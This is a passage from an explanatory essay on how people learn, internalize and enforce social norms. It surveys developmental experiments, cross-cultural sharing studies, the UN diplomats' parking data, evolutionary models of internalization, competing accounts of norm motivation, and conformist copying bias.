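Other researchers think people follow norms mostly to avoid blame or to do what others expect of them. If so, people should stop following a norm when the blame and expectations stop. Sripada and Stich's supporters point to anonymous experiments in which people give money to strangers they will never meet again, or pay to punish a cheat. Chudek and Henrich add that cooperating and punishing in the locally approved way activates the same reward circuits in the brain as receiving cash, and that breaking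 a promise requires more activity in regions involved in self-control. This evidence somewhat favours internalization, but people who have been watched all their lives might well follow norms in a laboratory out of habit, and we can't tell from activity in reward circuits what a person finds rewarding.

### How early children learn and enforce norms

Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a move that broke the game's rules. In a control condition, it made the same move in a context where the move broke no rule. Children of both ages objected to the puppet or tried to correct it more often when the move was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Since the move was the same in both conditions, the children weren't just reacting to an odd movement.

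These children neither gained nor lost anything by correcting the puppet. Stronger evidence comes from five-year-olds, who protest when someone breaks the rules of a competitive game, even when the violation would benefit the children themselves (research summarised in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026).

Children's sharing starts to differ between societies somewhat later, at around age 7 to 10. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied eight very different societies and found that what people in a society judged to be right predicted how generously its adults behaved. Children became responsive to new norms in a similar way across societies, at about the same stage of middle childhood when their sharing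 began to diverge.

House's team tested responsiveness with a game in which children chose whether to divide things generously or selfishly with someone else. Before choosing, children aged 4 to 15 in six societies watched a video of a local adult, who either called one choice right and the other wrong or said that both were OK. In all six societies, children chose the generous option more often when the adult had called it right than when the adult had said both were OK. The effect emerged between the ages of 6 and 8 and grew through childhood, and by 10 the children behaved much like local adults. Punishment develops similarly. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) reports that, among 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, children began to punish selfishness toward others in middle childhood.

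The video shows that an adult's verdict can change what a child does a few minutes later. Sensitivity to norms might also explain why children from different societies diverge, but the fact that both develop at the same age doesn't establish this, because many children are also starting school and spending more time away from their parents then.

### Children in an unfamiliar neighbourhood

In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) tested how quickly children pick up the norms of a new place. They showed 99 children from the Boston area, aged 9 to 11, a slideshow of an invented "Neighborhood X". Half the children saw residents putting their rubbish in a bin, returning dropped money and cleaning off graffiti. The other half saw the same residents littering, pocketing the money and spraying the graffiti. Each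 child then divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child who supposedly lived there.

Children who saw the bad neighbourhood gave a median of 5 quarters, compared with 6 for those who saw the good one. The bad-neighbourhood group had 3.4 times the odds of giving fewer quarters (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.2). The slides didn't show anyone sharing coins with another child, so the children must have generalised. They also drew conclusions about recycling and other things the slides didn't show.

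The children's own views about whether littering and similar acts are acceptable didn't change, and the neighbourhood they had seen made no clear difference to how much they helped the experimenters with a tedious code-writing task at the end. They had picked up a local norm and adjusted to it without internalizing it, though one slideshow is very little exposure to a culture. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that the children may have been less generous because they saw the residents as outsiders, or wanted to punish them. The sample was mostly white and well-off, and since most of the children already shared about equally, the good neighbourhood had little room to make them more generous.

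Adults can be just as flexible. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who often move between camps. How much a person gave in a cooperation game depended on what others in their current camp gave, not on what that person had given before. If the Hadza have internalized anything here, it may be a general rule about fitting in with the people around them rather than a particular level of generosity.

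### Sharing in the Congo Basin

Lew-Levy and colleagues worked in two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers both live. Among the BaYaka, people are obliged to share what they have, and others have a right to demand it. The Bandongo treat resources as family property and keep closer track of debts. The two groups also have rules for exchanging meat, crops and labour with each other. The researchers predicted that children would learn to share as adults do within their own group before they learned to do so with the other group.

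The researchers tested this on 179 people, ranging from 5-year-olds to adults. Each player could either take two sweets or take one and give one to somebody else. Players made this choice twice, once with a recipient from their own group and once with a recipient from the other group. The researchers then estimated the age by which 95 percent of the change from an infant's rate of sharing to an adult's had taken place.

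| | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| BaYaka | 11.5 years (5.1–18.3) | 12.5 years (6.0–19.2) |
| Bandongo | 13.3 years (6.2–20.2) | 12.2 years (6.1–18.4) |

The brackets give 89 percent intervals, which cover most of childhood. The probability that children learned the rules for their own group first was 0.57 for the BaYaka and 0.43 for the Bandongo. Both are close to even odds and below the 0.75 threshold that the team had set in advance for support.

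Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children acquire both kinds of norm by middle childhood. This seems too strong, because the model put the infant rate of sharing at 0.42 and the adult rates between 0.36 and 0.45, which left hardly any change from which to estimate when children acquire the norms. The game may also be a poor measure of these norms. BaYaka adults shared only about 40 percent of the time, although their community expects almost unconditional sharing. The researchers doubt that giving sweets to anonymous strangers reflects how people share with those they know.

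The interviews are more informative. Of 31 BaYaka adults, 24 said they had learned to share within their group by watching and imitating others, and only 4 by instruction. Among 35 Bandongo, 22 mentioned instruction and 8 mentioned watching. Children in neighbouring communities can evidently learn norms in quite different ways. One possible reason for the difference is that Bandongo rules depend more on who is asking and what that person is owed, which makes them harder to learn by watching.

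### Diplomats' parking tickets

Parking in New York provides a test of internalization among adults. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let UN diplomats ignore parking tickets there. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) compared unpaid tickets among diplomats from almost 150 countries. Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt left significantly more tickets unpaid. Kuwait's diplomats averaged about 250 a year each and Egypt's about 140, while those from Sweden, Norway and Japan had none. In 2002 the authorities gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent.

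This is close to a devaluation test, since immunity removed the usual legal reason for obeying the rule. All the diplomats lived in the same city and had much the same legal protection, so local enforcement can't explain the differences between countries. Something they brought from home must have mattered. The Swedish and Norwegian diplomats behaved as if they had internalized a norm about obeying the law, or at least about paying for breaking it.

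But there are other explanations. A foreign ministry might discipline a diplomat whose tickets embarrassed the country, and colleagues might disapprove, so immunity removed only one kind of sanction. The diplomats may also have acted from habit. *How we learn social norms* suggests that people sometimes store a norm as a default that they follow when they have no clear alternative. Such a default could look like internalization until someone has a good reason to park illegally. Resentment may also have contributed, since an earlier version of Fisman and Miguel's paper found more violations among diplomats from countries with less favourable views of the United States.

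The sudden fall in 2002 suggests that most offenders already knew the rule and followed it mainly to avoid penalties once the city enforced it. Some may also have internalized a different norm, under which officials are entitled to small privileges. Fisman and Miguel's data can separate the effect of the city's enforcement from the effect of what diplomats brought with them, but they don't show how much of the second effect came from norms that diplomats followed for their own sake. It would help to know how diplomats parked when neither their ministry nor their colleagues could find out.

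### How internalization might evolve

Internalization looks like a bad deal for the individual, who gives up real benefits for the sake of a rule. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, used computer simulations to find out when it could evolve anyway. The simulated people live in groups and decide whether to join in a collective task and whether to punish those who don't. Each chooses whatever gives the highest utility, which in its basic form is:

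U(x, y) = (1 − η) × π(x, y) + η × (vₓ × x + vᵧ × y)

Here x is 1 if the person joins in and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the person punishes free riders and 0 if not. π is the material payoff, including the losses from joining in, punishing and being punished. vₓ and vᵧ are the values of joining in and of punishing under the group's norm. The trait η, which lies between 0 and 1 and passes from parent to child, is the person's ability to internalize norms. Someone with η = 0 cares only about material payoffs, and someone with η = 1 cares only about the norm.

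In a simplified example with made-up numbers, each person in a group of 16 who joins in gives up 1 unit and produces 8 units, which the group shares equally. The person gets back 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 from their own contribution, a net loss of 0.5, but if everyone joined in, each would gain 8 − 1 = 7. Six people have η = 0.2 and the other ten have η = 0.

In the first case, only joining in has value under the norm, with vₓ = 0.5. For the six, joining in changes utility by 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3, so they stay at home, and so do the other ten.

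Now suppose that only punishing has value under the norm, with vᵧ = 0.5. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.1 and each free rider's by 0.2. For the six, punishing changes utility by 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.02, so they do it. A free rider then loses 5 × 0.2 = 1 if they are one of the six, or 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 if not. Both losses exceed the 0.5 gained by staying at home, so all sixteen join in, including the ten who don't care about the norm.

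Gavrilets and Richerson found the same pattern in their simulations. Internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, but it evolved much more easily and changed behaviour far more when groups promoted punishment of free riders. Promoting only participation was not effective. Most simulated individuals usually developed an intermediate level of internalization, though some simulations produced a few who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few who were immune to norms.

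Competition between groups spreads the trait. Within a group, people who internalize less do better because they avoid the losses that come with punishing others. But groups with enough punishers cooperate and outgrow the others. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa (2024) rebuilt the model with groups of 16 and ran it for 30,000 generations, starting with η at 0.05 or below. With a norm that strongly favoured punishing, average η rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, more than 80 percent of people cooperated, and 30 to 50 percent punished.

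They also found that a norm could be too demanding to sustain cooperation. When it put the highest possible value on cooperating (vₓ = 1) and a moderate value on punishing (vᵧ = 0.5), only about 3 percent of people ended up cooperating. This is probably because such a norm makes anyone with a fairly high η cooperate even when nobody else does, so free riders in the same group exploit them and have more children than they do.

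These models show only that internalization could have evolved this way. They rely on strong competition between groups, and they take the norm as given. In Kido and Takezawa's version, the norm stays the same in every generation and favours only cooperation and punishment, although real norms can be useless or harmful. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) relaxes this by also letting people internalize a norm of not cooperating, and by allowing internalization to die out. In that model, internalization matters more because many offences go undetected, and punishment can't deter someone who expects to get away with it.

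### Heyes's challenge

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024) agrees that norms are everywhere and that human cooperation depends on them, but doubts that we inherit mental mechanisms specifically for them. Heyes compares such abilities to gadgets that each generation builds anew. Fluent readers, for example, take in words automatically, but writing is far too recent for evolution to have given us a reading mechanism. Children learn both the particular alphabet and the skill of reading itself from other people.

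In Heyes's account, part of norm psychology is general-purpose learning that we share with many animals. A child whose mother scolds her for grabbing food learns not to grab, much as a rat learns to avoid a lever that signals a shock. The other part is explicit and specific to norms, and includes thinking about rules, judging that someone has broken one, and saying so. Children build this part from reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through years of interaction with people who already have it.

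Heyes also objects to Sripada and Stich's definition of a norm as a rule in the head. If the rule is a sentence in the head, the definition assumes an answer to the question researchers are trying to settle. If the rule is something else, it is unclear how it differs from any other mental representation. Heyes would rather start from the behaviour of people complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them.

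General learning could account for at least some internalization. The rats that kept pressing for a cue after the experimenters had spoiled the sugar had no norm psychology, but they had come to want the cue itself, which began as a means. Frequent scolding might similarly make grabbing food unpleasant in itself. A child's protest when a puppet breaks the rules of a game is harder to explain this way, so Heyes needs the explicit part too.

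Nativists argue that the machinery for learning and following norms is innate, because norms exist in all human societies, children respond to them early and without teaching, and people follow them even when they don't benefit. Universality alone is weak evidence, because all societies correct their children. The same difficulty came up with disgust at faeces, which may be universal because toilet training is universal.

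The claim about teaching is also doubtful. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite reports that San parents in the Kalahari encourage eight-month-olds to give things to others, and that Aka caregivers in Central Africa may insult, hit or withhold food from children who refuse to share. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* notes that preschool children face intense pressure to share their things. People may also forget how much teaching they received. No BaYaka adult mentioned learning to share by being assigned to hand out food, but the researchers saw children carrying plates to other households every evening.

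A nativist can reply that children learn norms faster than their experience seems to justify. Three-year-olds can infer a rule from seeing an adult use an object once, and they hold others to it without being told to. Children in the societies that House and colleagues studied also became responsive to norms in similar ways, despite being raised very differently. But a three-year-old has already heard "no" and "not like that" thousands of times. A child who has learned that adults usually have a right way of doing things could reasonably guess that there is a right way to use a new object too.

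Heyes proposes to decide between the accounts with a "poverty-wealth scheme". Roughly, it supports the nativist account if children develop a skill despite little relevant experience, and the gadget account if the skill depends on how rich that experience was. Researchers could compare children whose parents often explain and enforce rules with children whose parents rarely do. Both accounts predict that the first group will know more rules, but only the gadget account clearly predicts that they will also be better at learning the rules of an unfamiliar game and at objecting when a puppet breaks them. Genes shared by parents and children could also explain such a difference, so an experiment would be better. Researchers could give some preschoolers several months of practice in talking about rules and then test them on an unrelated game.

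Another test would adapt Cook and Mineka's experiments, in which monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers after watching other monkeys react to both with the same fear. Children could learn either a rule about how people should use an object or an equally complicated fact about how people happen to use it, with the same amount of exposure and reward. If they learned the rule faster, that would suggest a readiness to learn norms, something like the monkeys' readiness to fear snakes. Some researchers have reported that people remember norms better than other information about behaviour. But adults could remember them better because they have spent years getting into trouble for forgetting rules, so the test would need very young children.

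If norm psychology is innate, children who are rarely corrected would know few local rules but could still learn them later. If it is learned, as Heyes argues, these children might also be worse at learning rules in general, and later teaching would have to develop that ability as well as teach the rules.

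## Where the motive to follow norms comes from

People can know a community's rules without wanting to follow them. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly gives the example of a historian who knows all about the norms of ancient Sparta but feels no urge to live by them. He also describes a driver who loves speed but stays under 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or if she knows there are no police on that stretch of road, she speeds up.

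Someone who keeps to 55 on the same empty road must have a different motive. Culture clearly supplied the rule, but it may not have supplied the motive. Perhaps obeying the rule satisfies an innate drive, such as the wish for approval, and culture only gave that drive a target. Or perhaps growing up in a culture creates a new motive.

### Approval as a reward

Approval is the most obvious candidate for the source of this motive because praise and scolding can work like any other reward and punishment. They can also spare the learner harm. A child who gets shouted at for picking a poisonous mushroom learns to leave it alone without having to eat it. Praise and scolding also come quickly. When a crop fails, a farmer may not know whether to blame the seed, the weather or the planting, but an experienced neighbour can frown at bad planting while it is happening. This kind of learning depends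 on the neighbour not wanting to mislead the farmer, so it probably worked best at first among relatives and people who depended on one another.

The liking for approval could be an acquired incentive, since babies often see a smiling face just before they get food or comfort. But Byrnes thinks it is innate. In Byrnes's 2025 account of Approval Reward, people feel good when someone they like or admire has good feelings about them, and bad when that person has bad feelings about them.

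This alone doesn't explain the driver on the empty road, who has no audience. Byrnes proposes that imagining approval is also rewarding, though less so than getting it. If a teenager's friends like baggy jeans, putting on a pair feels good even at home alone, because the teenager briefly imagines how the friends would react. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride, and would not be surprised if some people imagined how others see them 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, which would make this guess hard to check.

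The same habit might affect which desires people regard as their own. Someone who enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone, and whose friends admire readers, will probably think of reading as what they really want and blame their walks on restlessness. If their friends admired walkers instead, they might complain of being addicted to a silly book. Byrnes suggests that people usually think about themselves by picturing themselves from the outside, so the desires that others admire are more pleasant to think about. If so, culture influences which desires people want to have, as well as what they do.

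People value some people's approval more than others'. A 13-year-old may copy the norms of 17-year-olds while ignoring those of 40-year-olds or breaking them on purpose. Byrnes thinks most rebels also follow norms, but get them from other people, such as musicians or film characters.

Byrnes also proposes a brain circuit that would produce Approval Reward, and this is the most speculative part of the account. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem switches on when a person thinks about somebody else and briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably a guess about what the other person feels, and the circuit treats it as one. The other person's pleasure then feels good if they are a friend and bad if they are an enemy.

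Byrnes argues that the circuit behind compassion and spite also makes people want others to like them. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact. When Ahmed looks someone in the eye, he is usually thinking about that person, so that person's wish for Ahmed to feel good becomes a wish for Ahmed to feel good about them.

Byrnes proposes that one circuit explains both compassion and the wish for approval, but calls these proposals new, speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to register whether someone is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes guesses how they work by analogy with hunger, where one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each inhibits the other. People may well enjoy imagined approval even if this circuit doesn't exist.

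### How punishment could begin

One reader of Byrnes's account objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms better than it explains why they enforce them. If people approve of honesty, being honest earns their approval. But punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, onlookers wouldn't see it that way, so nobody would have this reason to start. Sympathy for victims could explain why people began to punish harmful acts, but it doesn't explain why they also mock each other for harmless things like wearing the wrong clothes.

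Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. In the first step, people get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's pleading makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see Beth as an enemy, for the moment, and wants to punish her.

In the second step, people notice how often this happens and learn that someone who is angry about an action probably dislikes it. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will conclude that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects this and enjoys the thought of it, so punishing Ella becomes attractive. The same would be true if Doris cared about baggy jeans instead, which explains why people punish harmless offences.

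This seems a reasonable answer to the objection, although Byrnes admits he has not worked out what makes Alice start treating Beth as an enemy. The answer also matters for the larger account, because in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, internalization changed behaviour mainly when it led people to punish free riders.

### A motive of its own

If norm psychology includes a wish to enforce norms, the problem of how punishment starts doesn't arise. Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, build on Sripada and Stich's model, in which a stored norm makes people want both to follow it and to punish anyone who breaks it. They add that this motive can be strong enough that people sacrifice themselves for a group or a cause.

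In the later essay, Kelly describes several possible sources of this motive. Norm psychology might get its motivational force from basic emotions. For example, a rule about purity might draw on disgust, so that people who break it seem contaminated as well as wrong. Norm psychology might also draw on a wider range of sources, including ordinary desires and young children's urge to imitate. Imitation could explain why children comply with a norm, but it less easily explains why they would punish others, so the motives to comply and to punish may have different origins.

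The most ambitious possibility is that the motive is psychologically basic, meaning that it belongs to norm psychology itself and isn't derived from disgust, approval or anything else. Kelly notes that Sripada and Stich's model suggests this view, since it shows the motives to comply and punish separately from the emotions. But Kelly doesn't endorse the view, and says only that nobody has ruled it out.

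The view that the motive to follow norms is basic would gain support if other animals had the same motive. Carruthers has argued that curiosity is basic because many animals seem to have it. A similar argument will probably be harder to make for norms, because most researchers think only humans have them, although some who study animal minds disagree. The motive could still be basic if it evolved recently, after humans began living in groups that enforced norms. Researchers would then have to test every other possible source and show that none is enough to explain the motive. This kind of argument is never very secure, because the true source may be one that nobody thought to test.

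If the motive to follow norms is basic, it would be innate, and culture would supply only the rules it attaches to. Heyes, who doubts that humans inherit any mechanism specifically for norms, would presumably reject an inherited motive to follow them too.

### The sense of should

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, try to explain the motive without an innate wish for approval or a dedicated norm mechanism. They focus on ordinary social pressure, such as the pressure to hold in a cough in a quiet hallway or to wait until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet. They argue that people often do these things because they feel they should do what others expect, not because they hope for praise or fear blame.

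The explanation starts with energy. The brain uses about 20 percent of a person's energy, and part of that goes on processing information that the brain did not predict. Other people are a major source of such surprises. In the paper's example, Amelia does something that Bob did not expect. Bob learns from this and may change how he behaves, so Amelia can no longer predict him as well as before. By surprising Bob, she has made her own surroundings more surprising. In simplified form:

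Amelia's surprise ∝ |b − p|

Here b is what Amelia does and p is what Bob predicts she will do. Both are lists of features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose Bob invites Amelia to dinner and expects her to take off her shoes, eat the soup and stay for coffee, so p is (1, 1, 1). If she does everything except take off her shoes, b is (0, 1, 1) and the difference is 1. If she does none of the three, the difference is 3, and on average she should have more trouble predicting what Bob will do next.

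It doesn't matter what Bob expects or why. If he expected guests to keep their shoes on, taking them off would surprise him. This would explain how a historical accident can survive as a norm even if nobody punishes those who break it. Theriault and colleagues mention the medieval Catholic Church's ban on marriage between cousins, which some historians think the Church introduced partly to acquire property that would otherwise have stayed within clans. Someone can obey such a rule today without knowing or caring how it began.

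In this account, people learn the sense of should from experience. Surprises cause bodily arousal, which often feels unpleasant, and children gradually discover that they can avoid it by doing what others expect. This requires them to predict other people and work out what is expected of them. Theriault and colleagues therefore think that young children may feel uneasy in unpredictable company well before they feel any obligation to conform. The resulting feeling is a dislike of violating expectations, whatever they are.

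They point out that their formula closely resembles an earlier model of guilt, which Luke Chang and colleagues tested with a game. An investor gives money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee can return as much or as little as they like. The trustee's utility is:

U = M − S − θ × (E − S)

M is the money the trustee holds, S is the amount they return, E is the amount they think the investor expects back, and θ is how much they mind returning less than that. If θ is 1.2, a trustee who has 40 dollars and thinks the investor expects 20 returns the 20, because keeping everything is worth 40 − 1.2 × 20 = 16 and returning 20 is worth 20. If θ is 0.5, keeping everything is worth 30, so the trustee keeps it all. In the experiment, trustees generally returned about what they thought the investor expected.

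The result fits the sense of should, but it fits Approval Reward just as well, since a trustee might imagine how pleased or disappointed the investor would be. Separating the two accounts would require a case in which disapproval is perfectly predictable. For example, an aunt might complain in the same words whenever a guest leaves before coffee, and one guest might always leave before coffee. The sense of should predicts little discomfort for this guest, because nobody is surprised. Approval Reward predicts that the guest will still feel bad if they like the aunt, and many guests probably would feel bad.

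Pleasant surprises are also a problem for the theory. An unusually generous present violates expectations, but people usually enjoy giving one. Theriault and colleagues reply that arousal can feel good in some situations, and that someone who expects a present expects some surprise anyway. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the same amount of surprise can count as either a burden or a pleasure. They also say that the exact relation between surprise and energy use is unknown, so the energy saved by taking off one's shoes might be too small to matter.

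More direct evidence is limited. PsyPost's *Your bodily awareness guides your morality, new neuroscience study suggests* reports that people who were better at sensing signals from their own bodies made moral choices closer to what their community preferred. We would expect this if people use bodily discomfort to track what others expect. But the finding is a correlation, and the discomfort people feel when they imagine disapproval is also a bodily signal.

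A similar motive may arise when people do things together. Leibo, Levine and colleagues, in *I Know I Should*, summarise work by John Michael and Luca Tummolini on the "sense of commitment". Two people assembling furniture together have to adjust to what each expects of the other. This makes their expectations obvious, and each becomes reluctant to disappoint the other, even if one would rather stop. Norms might grow out of many such occasions.

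The original theory of the sense of should left out moral convictions that lead people to defy everyone around them, but Jordan Theriault-Brown has since extended it to cover them in *Our brains use morality to save energy*. People also predict their own behaviour, and someone who gave up their deepest principles would have to rebuild their whole picture of who they are. Theriault-Brown suggests that this is why some people die for a cause. Dying doesn't save energy, so the explanation works only if the dread of betraying oneself, which is useful in everyday life, can persist when it no longer saves any.

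### Values as concepts learned from culture

Beren Millidge gives culture a larger role than any of these accounts do. Millidge argued in 2023 that values such as loyalty begin as concepts that the cortex learns by predicting what a person will see and hear, especially speech, much as a language model learns from text. Like the historian of Sparta, a child may at first understand loyalty without caring about it.

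The concept becomes attractive partly through praise and partly through association. Adults describe loyalty with words like "good", which already have pleasant associations, and the brain tends to give similar values to concepts it represents as similar. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose "being a good citizen" has a value of 10 for someone, and each related concept gets a share of that value based on how closely the person associates the two. If recycling has an association of 0.2, it gets a value of 2. After years of hearing about recycling and good citizenship together, the association might be 0.7 and the value 7, even if nobody has ever praised this person for recycling. Millidge thinks propaganda works this way, and that this helps explain why people who agree on one political question often agree on others with no logical connection to it.

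Once a person has a concept such as loyalty, it can affect what they do in two ways. They can ask what a loyal friend would do and plan accordingly, which in Millidge's account can bypass the reward system entirely. The cortex can also influence the reward system, so that acting loyally starts to feel good. It seems to influence fear in a similar way when people see a snake and realise it is only a photograph.

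Millidge thinks innate drives dominate when people are hungry or in danger. People who are safe and well fed get little guidance from their drives, so they rely more on their culture's ideas about what they should do. Cultural roles should therefore be powerful in comfortable times and begin to collapse when they threaten people's basic needs. Millidge believes the core of this account is right but describes much of it as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

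The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that drives remain active after people have eaten. Because people also had to reproduce, evolution probably gave them drives for things like social status, which persist in comfortable lives. Drives also influence which concepts people learn. Kulveit suspects that the values people put into words often take over a deeper drive. For example, someone with strong compassion might encounter a movement whose theory implies that building up the movement is the best way to care for others. People may hold some of the values they learn from language only because those values spread easily.

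Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding and that the drive for it influences which values spread. But people usually get status by living up to the values of those around them, so the same drive can produce very different behaviour in different places. Millidge also didn't think it was necessarily bad for a value to take over an existing drive, since any goal from outside a person has to get its force from a motive they already have.

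This reply concedes a lot and brings Millidge's view even closer to Byrnes's. The remaining difference is that Millidge thinks people can act on a concept without being rewarded for it. To test this, researchers would need to find a value that people acquired through association alone, without any real or imagined approval. The experiment with plastic discs came fairly close, but it couldn't rule out approval.

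### Where the predictions differ

The table compares what the four accounts predict in three situations. Some predictions come from the researchers, and others are inferences from what they wrote.

| | Nobody is watching | Little concern for approval | Moving to a new community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval Reward | People mostly comply, with some pride, but less if they are sure nobody will find out | Weak motive to follow norms | Norms change as people come to admire new friends |
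| Basic motive | People comply unless a stronger motive wins | Motive can be as strong as in anyone else | Old norms persist, along with an urge to enforce them |
| Sense of should | People comply out of a learned dislike of violating expectations | Motive remains if they dislike unpredictability | Norms change once people learn what others expect |
| Learned concepts | People comply if they value the concept and their basic needs are met | Values learned by association remain | Norms change slowly, as associations change |

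All four accounts can explain why some people obey rules in private, so the diplomats who paid for parking despite their immunity don't help us choose between them. It would be more useful to know whether the motive fades when people repeatedly break a norm in secret. Byrnes compares breaking a norm in secret to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the fear. But someone who sat on the box every day would probably get used to it, and someone who broke a norm every day without anyone finding out might stop feeling bad about it. The sense of should ought to fade too, since a secret act surprises nobody. If the motive is basic, we have less reason to expect it to fade.

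Leibo and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Giulia Andrighetto, Daniela Grieco and Luca Tummolini that points to legitimacy as another influence. It found that people complied with norms when nobody was watching if they thought others' expectations were legitimate. The formula for the sense of should doesn't include legitimacy, so it treats reasonable and unreasonable expectations alike.

One way to test whether people follow norms because they want approval is to study people who care little about it. Sociopaths are a poor choice for this test, although Byrnes thinks they feel little or no Approval Reward. That would explain why they are so willing to make others pity them, when most people dislike looking pathetic. But Byrnes traces sociopathy to low bodily arousal, which would weaken compassion as well, so if sociopaths break norms, we can't tell which deficit is responsible. It would be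 better to study people who feel normal compassion and don't care what others think of them, but still insist on following rules. Their behavior is hard to explain by Approval Reward, but easy to explain if the motive to follow norms is basic.

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when someone moves to a new community. Theriault and colleagues hold that only current expectations matter, which implies that newcomers will adopt local norms as soon as they understand them. Until then, newcomers will often guess wrong and find conversation stressful, and some may avoid the locals altogether. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri also predicts rapid change. In her theory, which Kelly and Davis contrast with their own, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that others follow it and think they should too. Under Approval Reward, a newcomer might keep an old norm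 for as long as they still imagine a grandmother's reaction.

The Hadza match their generosity to whichever camp they are in, which fits the accounts that predict rapid change. Those accounts don't fit a man who has lived for thirty years among friends who eat pork and still can't bring himself to try it. Both cases might be typical if the motive to follow a norm has different sources for different norms, one possibility Kelly describes. People who move should then keep norms that draw on disgust longer than norms about greetings or sharing. Researchers could test this by asking the same migrants about both kinds of norm over several years.

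## Copying majorities and copying prestigious people

A migrant who wants to fit in has to work out whom to copy. Colleagues may greet each other one way and neighbours another, and nobody has time to learn from everyone. Researchers who study cultural evolution think people choose using a few rough biases. Two of the best known are conformist bias, which favours whatever most people do, and prestige bias, which favours whatever respected people do. If people have these biases, they would help explain why neighbours come to want similar things while people in the next valley want something else.

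### What counts as conformist bias

Suppose 60 percent of a village eats pork, and each child copies one villager picked at random. About 60 percent of the children will eat pork too, so most of them have copied the majority without increasing its share. Researchers call this unbiased copying. A child has a conformist bias only if the chance of copying the majority is greater than the majority's share. *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) gives the example of someone who has a 90 percent chance of copying what 60 percent of people do.

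Other researchers use the word "conformity" more loosely. In work on animals it often means any copying of the majority, as *Conformity in mate choice* points out. In social psychology it usually means the behavior seen in experiments like Solomon Asch's, in which actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. People almost never made this mistake alone, but they went along with the actors about a third of the time. To do so they had to set aside something they already knew, which a child learning what to eat doesn't have to do.

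Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson expressed conformist bias as an equation in 1985:

p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of people who do something now, p′ is the share in the next generation, and D is the strength of the bias. When D is 0, copying is unbiased and p′ equals p. When D is 0.5, a share of 0.60 rises to 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.624, and a share of 0.40 falls to 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.376.

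The equation comes from imagining that each child looks at three adults. If all three eat pork, so does the child. If two do, an unbiased child eats pork with probability 2/3. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* gives the probability for a conformist child as 2/3 + D/3, which is about 0.83 when D is 0.5. Averaging over all the trios a child might meet gives the equation.

Small changes like the one from 0.60 to 0.624 add up. After ten generations, a village that started at 60 percent would be at about 97 percent, and one that started at 40 percent would be at about 3 percent. With unbiased copying, both would stay where they started, apart from chance.

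The bias can also keep villages different when people move between them. Suppose the two villages are the same size and 5 percent of each moves to the other every generation. With unbiased copying, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth each generation until they are alike. With D at 0.5, they settle at about 87 and 13 percent, because most newcomers' children take up the local habit. Theorists care about the difference between conformist bias and ordinary copying mainly because of this effect.

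### Do people copy majorities more than their share?

Young children pay attention to what other children do. In *Majority-Biased Transmission in Chimpanzees and Human Children, but Not Orangutans*, Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2012) let sixteen two-year-olds watch four other children use a box with three coloured sections. Dropping a ball into the right section released a chocolate drop. Three of the children dropped one ball each into the same section, and the fourth dropped three balls into another, so the watchers saw both sections used equally often. When the watchers got their own balls, they put 56 percent in the majority's section, 33 percent in the other child's section and 10 percent in the section that nobody had used.

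The two-year-olds preferred the majority's section, but this isn't conformist bias. A child who copied one of the four demonstrators at random would have followed the majority 75 percent of the time. The children did so only 63 percent of the time, even leaving out the balls that went into the unused section. Haun and colleagues acknowledge that their results could come from random copying. Chimpanzees put 72 percent of their balls in the majority's section and none in the single demonstrator's, which looks more like conformist bias, but only nine of them used the box.

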